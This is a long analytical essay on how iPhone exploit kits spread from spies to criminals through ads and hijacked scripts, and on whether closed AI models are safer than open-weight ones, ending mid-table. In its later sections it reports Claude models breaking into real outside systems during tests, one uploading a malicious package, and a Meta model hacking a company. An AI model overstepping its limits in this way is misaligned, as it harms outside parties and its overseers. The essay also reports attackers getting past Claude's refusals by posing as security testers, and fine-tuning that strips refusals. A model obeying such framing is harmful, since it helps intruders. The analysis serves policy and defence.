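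The criminals wanted money, so their software searched notes and images for the recovery phrases that open cryptocurrency wallets. It also had modules for stealing from 18 wallet apps. One of the criminals helped the investigators by mistake, publishing a test version of the kit with its internal names still readable.

Smalley reports that criminals used Coruna and fake Chinese-language finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from over 42,000 iOS devices. Jacobs, in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*, cites an iVerify estimate of tens of thousands of phones. The 42,000 devices are about one in 24,000 of the world's iPhones, far fewer than the 1.3 million Android devices with the XCPE backdoor, but too many for the attackers to have chosen each victim individually.

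iVerify called this the "first known mass iOS attack", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The attacks on Uyghurs have a fair claim to that description too, since they also hit every vulnerable visitor. What was new in 2025 was that thieves had the tools and did not care who the victims were.

In January 2024, thirteen months before Google first saw Coruna, Apple released iOS 17.3, which fixed the browser flaw Coruna used against the newest iOS versions it targeted. Owners who had installed that update were safe from every use of Coruna that Google observed.

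### The theft at Trenchant

Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole of iVerify, who told WIRED that the elaborate kit "took millions of dollars to develop". Cole thought the code had probably been written for the US government. Two former employees of the military contractor L3Harris later told TechCrunch that Trenchant, the company's hacking division, had built at least part of the kit. One said that Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component". Several exploits in the kit are named after birds, such as Cassowary and Terrorbird, as was Condor, a tool that one of the start-ups that became Trenchant had earlier sold to the FBI.

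Peter Williams, a general manager at Trenchant, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant's owner meant to sell these tools only to the US government and selected allies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million and the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, although Williams seems to have received only the $1.3 million that he had to forfeit. The announcement does not name the employer or the tools. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the employer as Trenchant and the buyer as Operation Zero, the broker that had advertised $20 million for phone exploits.

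This suggests a route from Trenchant to the Russian spies. According to the US Treasury, Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user and worked with a member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. That connection could explain how exploits reached criminals. Prosecutors said Williams had recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker.

The evidence that Coruna spread this way is circumstantial. Nobody has shown that it was among the eight components, and Google calls its spread "unclear". Cole considers Trenchant the best explanation but does not claim certainty. One argument for an American origin is that Coruna exploits two of the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones in Russia that Kaspersky exposed in 2023. Boris Larin of Kaspersky replied that the details of both flaws had long been public, so anyone could have used them.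 Smalley reports the tie to Williams as established, which goes further than the Justice Department does. The former employees' accounts make it likely that some of Coruna came from Trenchant, while Williams's part in its spread is plausible but unproven.

Whoever leaked it, the kit shows why the high price of exploits protects ordinary owners only for a time. A thief or second-hand buyer has not paid for the research behind an exploit, and can make money from victims the original customer would not have bothered to attack. Jacobs cites as a precedent EternalBlue, a Windows exploit attributed to America's National Security Agency that was stolen and later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks.

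### DarkSword becomes public

On 18 March 2026, two weeks after describing Coruna, Google disclosed a second set of iPhone exploits, called DarkSword. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), it combined six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Depending on the group using it, it could then copy messages, passwords, photos, location history and cryptocurrency wallets. Google had seen several groups use it since November 2025. One lured people in Saudi Arabia with a page that looked like Snapchat. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, used it in Turkey and Malaysia, and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna put it on more Ukrainian websites.

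DarkSword's exploits were much newer than Coruna's. According to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*, Apple fixed one of the kit's six flaws in July 2025, two in November, two in December and the last in February 2026, with iOS 26.3. Apple had therefore fixed at most three of them when Google first saw the kit in early November.

Help Net Security reports that a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within a week of the disclosure. Code that attacks phones through a web page is hard to keep secret because the attacker has to send it to every target. DarkSword was also written entirely in JavaScript, the usual language of web pages, and the copy of the data-stealing program that Google took from the Russian group's campaign still contained its programmers' comments.

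The leak quickly increased the number of groups using the code. Antipov (2026), in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, reported in early August that seven or eight independent groups were already using it. Apple already knew about the six flaws by then, so these groups needed to find people who had not updated.

### Delivery through ads and forgotten domains

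A hacked website is an inefficient way to find such people, since the kit cannot attack most visitors' phones. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) explains that criminals turned to advertising because advertisers can choose who sees an ad by type of phone, software version, location and interests. An attacker whose exploit works on iOS 18.5 can pay to reach only people who use that version and are interested in cryptocurrency.

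iVerify, where Parker is chief product officer, recorded DarkSword attacks by two different groups on the same person, who had no obvious value to spies. The first began when an ad loaded on Instagram while the person was scrolling. The second needed a click on a link. Parker calls the first kind "half-click", because the victim opens an app that shows ads but never touches the ad itself. iVerify believes that both groups wanted cryptocurrency.

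Spies had delivered attacks through ads before the thieves did. In October 2026 Citizen Lab described how Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company, bought space through mainstream ad exchanges and sent attack code only to chosen devices, while all others received an empty reply. Citizen Lab found at least 45 targeted devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera and linked the attacks to the spyware company Candiru. The same method can deliver a narrow or a broad attack, depending on how the buyer sets the filter.

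DeadTag, an operation documented by Scott Helme of the web-security company Report URI, exploited old scripts left on other people's websites. Many online shops load small scripts from analytics companies to count their visitors. When one such company let its web domain expire, a new owner registered it in September 2026, and shops that had forgotten to remove the old script began loading the new owner's code. This code sent some shoppers to traffic brokers, who sold the traffic to an investment scam, an online casino or a fake cryptocurrency exchange. The fake exchange's site checked for iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7.2 and attacked them with DarkSword. A separate group that bought traffic from DeadTag used Coruna as well.

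The MoldyRoost operation placed its own ads. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), published by the ad-security company Confiant, connects more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between 12 May and 17 November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Opening the page behind an ad was enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone. In November one of the operation's servers exposed its source code, which showed that it built a separate version of the attack for each sales channel so that the operators could credit every stolen wallet to the channel that had brought in the victim.

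On 16 November, a different attacker reached better-known websites by breaking into Optimizely, whose software lets companies test different versions of their web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Optimizely Flaw Exploited to Serve Malicious Code* reports that Helme's team found malicious code in the scripts of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. For about 19 hours, the code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own and copied payment card details. It also delivered Coruna and DarkSword to iPhones.

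### Outdated Android phones

Most of these campaigns targeted iPhones, but in November 2026 the French security company Sekoia described one that also targeted Android. Sekoia links it, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) lists three ways the group reached its victims. It planted code on real websites, such as that of a Ukrainian gas producer. It set up copies of two sites, one for a London hotel near the Ministry of Defence. And for a week from 27 August, it took over the script of Plerdy, a Ukrainian analytics service that thousands of websites use.

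The code identified each visitor's phone and ran an attack that matched it. On iPhones with iOS 16.7, it took cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. On iPhones with iOS 18.5, it ran a version of DarkSword that took almost everything on the phone. On Android, the attack worked only in Chrome versions 139 to 145, except 143, and only on phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. It stopped if the phone was a Galaxy S25 Ultra. The Android attack took cookies, saved passwords, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords, according to Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine's Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026).

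Every flaw in the campaign already had a fix. Google had repaired the Chrome flaw in March 2026 and included the chip fix in its August 2025 bulletin. The Android attack needed both flaws, and Chrome updates itself through the Play Store, so people with a current browser were protected from this attack even if their phone maker never delivered the chip fix. An old iPhone is harder to protect in this respect than an old Android phone, because every iPhone browser relies on Apple's WebKit, which Apple normally updates along with iOS.

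The group's earlier attacks were more selective. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024, which used the same exploits as the spyware companies Intellexa and NSO. The code in that campaign looked for cookies from particular websites (Infosecurity Magazine, *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices*), whereas the 2026 version took any it found. Sekoia could not tell whether the attackers were targeting visitors to specific sites or planned to steal data from every outdated phone and sort through it later. In either case, people of no interest to Russian intelligence could lose their data by visiting a compromised website that week.

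Criminals can also buy cheap, ready-made kits for spying on Android phones. Smalley reports iVerify's view that a large supply of these kits now lets attackers take over phones remotely with little effort. iVerify gives no Android figure comparable to its iPhone rate, so it is unclear how much of this is new. Criminals could already persuade Android owners to install spyware, as the makers of UltraMob did with fake phone-company websites, so they had less need of expensive browser exploits.

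### Exposure and infection

The largest numbers in these accounts describe how many people might have been exposed to an attack. When DarkSword became public, iVerify estimated that the two kits "likely affect hundreds of millions of unpatched devices". This estimate covers all phones with vulnerable software, and most of their owners probably never visited a dangerous page. The campaign figures can be misread in a similar way.

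| Campaign | Known exposure | Infected phones | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna on fake finance sites, late 2025 | Unknown | Over 42,000, an estimate | Smalley |
| Plerdy, August to September 2026 | Hundreds of websites for a week | No figure | Infosecurity Magazine |
| DeadTag, 2026 | 135 million visits a month to sites that loaded its code | No figure | Help Net Security |
| Optimizely, November 2026 | Websites of 178 organisations for about 19 hours | None confirmed | Infosecurity Magazine |

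An example shows how far apart DeadTag's two numbers could be. Suppose that iPhones make a fifth of the 135 million monthly visits, or 27 million, and that one in twenty of those phones has a vulnerable version of iOS. That leaves 1.35 million visits. If the brokers send one in a hundred of these to a site with an exploit kit, and the attack works half the time, the result is

1,350,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 6,750 infections a month

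If the brokers send one in ten, the result is 67,500. Repeat visits by the same people would lower both results. These shares are invented and the real ones are unknown, so the headline figure of 135 million could mean thousands of infections or many tens of thousands.

The Optimizely case is a reason not to assume that every phone served an exploit kit was compromised. Computer Crime Research Center's *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) reports that the security firm Cynet saw phones retrieve the kits but could not confirm that any physical device had been compromised. The roughly $7,000 that investigators traced on the first day went to the wallets behind the address-swapping script, which did not need to break into a phone. Hindustan Times' *People advised to keep an eye on bank accounts after third-party cyberattack* reports that Reuters could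 not establish whether the code had compromised anyone.

Still, the absence of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because a restart can erase the evidence of DarkSword, and DeadTag's servers sent nothing to the data centres and VPNs that researchers often use. The best evidence that many attacks succeed comes from iVerify's forensic scans, in which these kits made up most of the spyware found. In businesses, the employees whose devices it found infected were mostly ordinary staff.

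Spyware sold to governments may also be reaching people who are not obvious targets. Starks reports that Apple sent warnings about mercenary spyware to the children of a bus driver and a stay-at-home mother in Ottawa, and to a limousine driver in Australia. iVerify takes this as a sign that anyone can be a target. But the limousine driver may have been targeted because of the passengers, and a handful of cases cannot show how common such warnings are.

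### The warnings from Telegram and WhatsApp

In late November 2026 Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale" and that opening a website could be enough. Telegram began sending a warning to every user with an older version of iOS. The maker of the cryptocurrency app Trust Wallet had warned its customers about Coruna and DarkSword earlier in the month.

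WhatsApp went further on 30 November. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), the app logs people out when it detects signs that someone has compromised their phone, and keeps them out until they update iOS. It also warns others with vulnerable versions. Over the following weeks, WhatsApp planned to require all of them to update, even without signs of an attack, and to refuse new accounts on vulnerable phones.

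WhatsApp has good reason to care, because its encryption protects messages in transit but not from someone who controls the phone. Its rule may work better than another notice from Apple, since people who ignore an update for months may not be willing to lose their messages. The rule burdens owners who deliberately avoided a new version of iOS and anyone whose phone is too old to run a version WhatsApp accepts.

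Neither company named the malware or published a number of victims, so "massive scale" is only Durov's description. The Hacker News infers from the timing and the method that both warnings concerned Coruna and DarkSword. Each messaging company has hundreds of millions of iPhone users and presumably had some evidence before warning them, but outsiders cannot judge how much.

### Uniform phones and uniform fixes

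These attacks can be read as evidence against Apple's model, because iPhones are so alike that one kit can reach many people. Crowdfense's director made the same point in 2019 to explain exploit prices. Coruna could attack more than four years of iOS releases with five exploit chains, while the Android attack that Sekoia found needed particular versions of Chrome and one company's chips.

An attacker can take over more phones with one kit when the phones are alike. Suppose a million iPhones and a million Android phones visit a hacked site, and a tenth of each lack the latest fixes. A kit that works on every outdated iPhone takes over 100,000. If the Android kit works only on phones with a certain chip, and 30% of the outdated ones have that chip, the kit takes over 30,000. The attacker can close the gap by adding exploits for other chips, at some expense. The developers of NoVoice did roughly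 that, using almost as many exploits for old Android flaws as Google found in Coruna. The variety of Android phones makes a mass attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

The other reading is that these attacks mostly show the danger of old software. Google found that Coruna did not work against the latest iOS, and Apple said the same about the Optimizely attack. Sekoia concluded that, on both Android and iOS, "a user running an up-to-date operating system is safe from these attacks." The uniformity of iPhones also helps defenders, because a fix that blocks one necessary step in DarkSword stops it on every iPhone that installs the update. The App Store made no difference, because the victims did not install an app.

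The second reading explains more of what happened in 2025 and 2026, since the thieves' victims had old software and most iPhone owners update within months. But being up to date protected people less reliably from the attackers who first used the exploits than from the thieves who came later. The exploit chains used against Uyghurs worked on the newest version of iOS at the time, and some of DarkSword's flaws had no fix when spies began to use it. Until Apple made its exception in April 2026, owners of newer iPhones also had to accept iOS 26 to stay up to date.

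MoldyRoost's exposed code suggests that criminals are trying to shorten the delay. It had one branch for phones already patched against DarkSword and another for iOS 26.3, the version that completed Apple's fixes in February. The files that would have carried out the iOS 26.3 attack were missing, so Roshan and Stein could not tell whether it worked. By November that version was nine months old, and the code showed no sign of an attack on iOS 27.

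## The claim that closed AI models are safer than open-weight ones

Apple could stop Coruna and DarkSword on any iPhone whose owner installed the update, because it can still change the software on phones it has sold. AI developers who publish a model's weights can't change or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, whatever they later learn about the model. The claim that closed models are safer rests mostly on the control developers keep by offering those models only through a service.

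### What a closed developer controls

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that belong to the developer or to a host it has chosen, so software can check the request before the model answers. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days and can block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that its tests had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on every subject. These are the company's own results, and the tests don't rule out tricks that work on a single subject.

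A developer that sees someone preparing an attack can close the account and search its records for other people doing the same thing. It can also tighten the safeguards for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

Closed developers can also decide who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and write working exploits, to a small group of companies, including Apple and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it launched two versions of one model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions, and Anthropic kept it again for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.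 Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos.

A publisher of weights can test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests and attach conditions to its licence. After release, the publisher cannot see what people ask the model or take the model back. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, but a customer who objects can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

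### The case for keeping weights private

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

Being unable to withdraw a model's weights matters most when tests have missed something. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can withdraw or fix it, but an open-weight model leaves the world exposed until defences catch up. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that could cause a pandemic. He thinks defending against the virus would take several years at best, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed,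 the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

Amodei does not conclude that governments should ban open weights. He argues that banning their use by American businesses would miss the likely culprits and protect companies like his from competition. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests should be used to determine whether open ones are more dangerous. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from distrust of free alternatives, so his opposition to a ban is stronger evidence of his views than his warnings are.

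The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a weaker commercial motive. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer of 2026, compares models' hacking abilities. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that people can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because no one controls access to the models, and that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack as these models improve.

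The main benefit of staged access is supposed to be time to prepare, and there is some evidence that it provides this. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, summarizes a paper that compares 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. After the 13 got the model, they disclosed about 120% more flaws. Each had been disclosing 29 a month and now disclosed roughly 36 more. The companies' in-house security staff found eight times as many flaws as before, up from 4 a month to 32.

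If open-weight models took six months to match Mythos Preview, this head start would be worth

13 × 36 × 6 = 2,808 extra flaws

disclosed before criminals had a tool of the same strength. The true benefit is probably smaller. Anthropic chose the companies, and the gain shrinks to about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Starting from the same 29 a month, that would be about 900 flaws. Some of the outside researchers who had been hunting for flaws in the 13 companies' software also moved to other companies' products. And a disclosed flaw is still dangerous on every device that lacks the fix, which on many Android phones can be a long time.

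### The case for publishing weights

The industry answered in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, even though OpenAI keeps its best models closed. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that if the world relies on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure.

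On security, the signatories argue that when many researchers can examine a model, more of them will find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They also argue that companies under attack from hackers with advanced AI need models of similar strength to find their own flaws first, and that few can get into a programme like Glasswing. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who is otherwise scathing about Meta, made a similar point about protecting voting and benefits systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

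Mozilla, which advocates open weights, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Researchers can take such a model apart and test it, but they cannot check everything it was trained on. Amodei also disputes the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Neither he nor the signatories offer measurements.

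Open-weight models have a more solid advantage in privacy. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't send their questions to anyone, whereas Anthropic keeps traffic to its latest models for a month, and Forrester warns customers that safety monitoring is now close to potential government access. Local models also work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on their phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

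The power to withdraw a model can also hurt the people who depend on it. *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026) reports that the US government effectively banned Anthropic's most powerful Claude models for several weeks in 2026 over security concerns. Customers who had built products on those models had no copy to fall back on. It would have been harder for a government to cut off a business that already had the weights. Many of the signatories sell chips, host open models or adapt them for customers, so they have as much money at stake as Anthropic does.

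### Marginal risk

Both sides can point to things a criminal might do with an open-weight model. The useful figure is the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of an open model is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by textbooks, search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked researchers to name a specific threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then measure how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. Most of the misuse studies they examined skipped some of these steps, and they concluded that there was too little evidence to judge the marginal risk in most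 areas.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, advising the government not to restrict open weights yet but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Both assessments concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, so they are more useful for deciding how to measure the risk than for judging how large it is now.

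The choice of baseline can make the risk look small indefinitely. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the expected harm by 10% over the one before. Each release looks minor by itself, but after ten releases the harm is

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the original

If each new open-weight model is compared with the last one, the added risk looks small enough to support nearly every release. If the comparison is with a world where releases had stopped earlier, the added risk looks much larger, but no government can recall the models already released.

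Events in 2026 provided a rough test of this claim. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. By the autumn, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open weights, considers it about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked.

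Lambert reconsidered a few weeks later, after so many critical flaws were disclosed in October that people were calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He expected an expensive change in how companies maintain software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. The surge in disclosures cannot show how much open weights contributed, because closed models were also finding flaws in those weeks, including several that Apple fixed in iOS 27.2.

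The most specific evidence of marginal risk comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public in its source code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim had only to visit a web page to be attacked. Specialists could already do this by hand, but the model makes it faster and cheaper and lets less skilled people try.

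Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page that carries it. That is true, but criminals have become good at that. MoldyRoost's operators bought ads that led iPhone owners to such pages, and they could presumably do the same to Firefox users.

### Misuse and accidents with both kinds of model

Tests of open-weight models support the worry about their safeguards. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some of these tasks have legitimate uses, so refusing is not always right, but a model that never refuses will also attempt them for criminals.

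Users can remove the safeguards that a publisher builds into an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little further training could undo a model's refusals. This worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and also on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers train their own versions. OpenAI could respond by screening the training data or ending the service, but Meta could do nothing about copies of Llama 2 that people already had. Amodei mentions recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer.

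Criminals and spies misuse closed models too, and the best accounts come from the developers. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The group got past Claude's refusals partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims, but only after the attacks had begun.

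These reports cannot show which kind of model criminals misuse more. Anthropic knows about the attacks because it could see them on its own service. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, investigators would have had to work out from the victims' systems that an AI was involved, and which one. A count of known cases will therefore make closed models look worse, even if criminals use open ones more.

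Closed models have also caused harm when nobody was misusing them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

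A Meta model also hacked another company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, cited the incident as an argument against Meta's plans. Keeping weights private did not help in such cases, because the developers were running the models themselves, but it does limit who can repeat the mistake. After Anthropic learned of the problem, it could change its own tests, but thousands of people running a downloaded model would each have to set up their tests safely.

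### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Closed developers' controls can keep a new ability away from the public only until an open-weight model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding the first day a public closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until one does.

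Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own combined index. In cybersecurity, AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 in October. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

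| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American model |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall | Four months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | Four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025 |
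| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | Six to seven months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | Four to six months on public tests, eight to ten on private ones |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers train them on similar questions. All of these lags are measured from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

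Mozilla's figure shows what a lag of this size means in practice. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can finish half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months makes their tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74 times as long

Mozilla also found that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Raschka's data give little support for a steadily shrinking gap. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

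A recent hacking test found a small gap between an open-weight model and one that only approved users can get. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, and Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so at least five DeepSeek attempts cost less than one with OpenAI's model. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general gap, but DeepSeek's disadvantage may hardly matter to an attacker who has time to try again.

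*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article in the security newsletter Risky Business, argued in June that open-weight models had already made limits on closed ones pointless. It interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments could no longer keep AI hacking abilities from criminals. Calling the limits pointless goes too far if open-weight models still trail closed ones in hacking by six months, because companies can fix many flaws in that time, though staged access only delays when criminals get these abilities.

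Keeping weights private also does not fully protect a model's capabilities, because other companies can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and he wants governments to deter industrial-scale distillation. The July letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts legal action against unlawful copying.

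### Who compares AI models with phones

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the iPhone to argue for open AI models in a July 2024 essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He complained that Apple taxed developers, applied arbitrary rules and stopped Meta from shipping new features on the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed AI in the same way. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes his wish to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" and uses iOS and Android to explain what closed and open mean.

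Zuckerberg argued in the essay that open AI would be safer because more people could examine it, but he was comparing it to open-source software such as Linux. His complaint about the iPhone, and the reply from Gruber (2024), who writes about Apple, were about control rather than malware. Gruber asked why Meta had not shipped the blocked features on Android, which is more open, and argued that iOS had succeeded because of Apple's control over it.

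Zuckerberg returned to the phone comparison in 2025, saying that Meta's belief in an open platform was partly "the legacy of what's happened with mobile platforms", according to AppleInsider. A few months later he was more cautious about safety, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In an August 2026 essay he again argued for distributing AI broadly, and his main worry was that a few companies or governments would control advanced AI. That month Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer.

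Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, made the most direct comparison in July 2026. Ma reports that Cox expects open and closed AI to coexist as Android and iOS do, with a controlled premium product beside a larger, more adaptable one. He expects open models to hold down prices and closed ones to set the standard for quality and safety. None of these writers comes closer to using phones as a security argument, but his remark about safety is a market forecast and cites no evidence from the phones' security record.

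Lambert briefly compared iPhones with Android phones in an article about the business prospects of open and closed models, and several readers objected that iPhones are not simply better. A reply in the Interconnects comments, apparently by Lambert, promised a fuller explanation of the "very apt analogy between Apple and the closed labs". The July 2026 letter does argue from security, but it refers to the open-source software of the 1980s and does not mention phones.

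## Where the comparison between phones and AI models holds and fails

Zuckerberg compared AI models with phones to complain about control, and Cox to forecast a market. Whether the comparison also holds for security depends largely on what happens after someone discovers a dangerous flaw.

### One flaw in four systems

Suppose outside researchers find a dangerous flaw in each of an iPhone, a certified Android phone, a closed AI model and an open-weight model that people have downloaded. On the phones, the flaw lets a malicious web page take over the device. In the models, it lets a user get detailed help with breaking into company networks by wording the request a certain way, even though the developer trained the model to refuse such requests.

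| | Who can notice it | Who can fix it | How long the fix takes | Who keeps the flawed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple, and researchers with a limited view of the phone | Apple | One day for current models once Apple is ready, three to ten weeks more for some old ones | Owners who don't update, and phones too old for any update |
| Certified Android phone | Google, phone and chip makers, and anyone who reads the public code | Google for the shared code, phone and chip makers for the rest | About five weeks after Google's bulletin with monthly updates, longer on other phones | Owners who don't update, and several hundred million phones without support |
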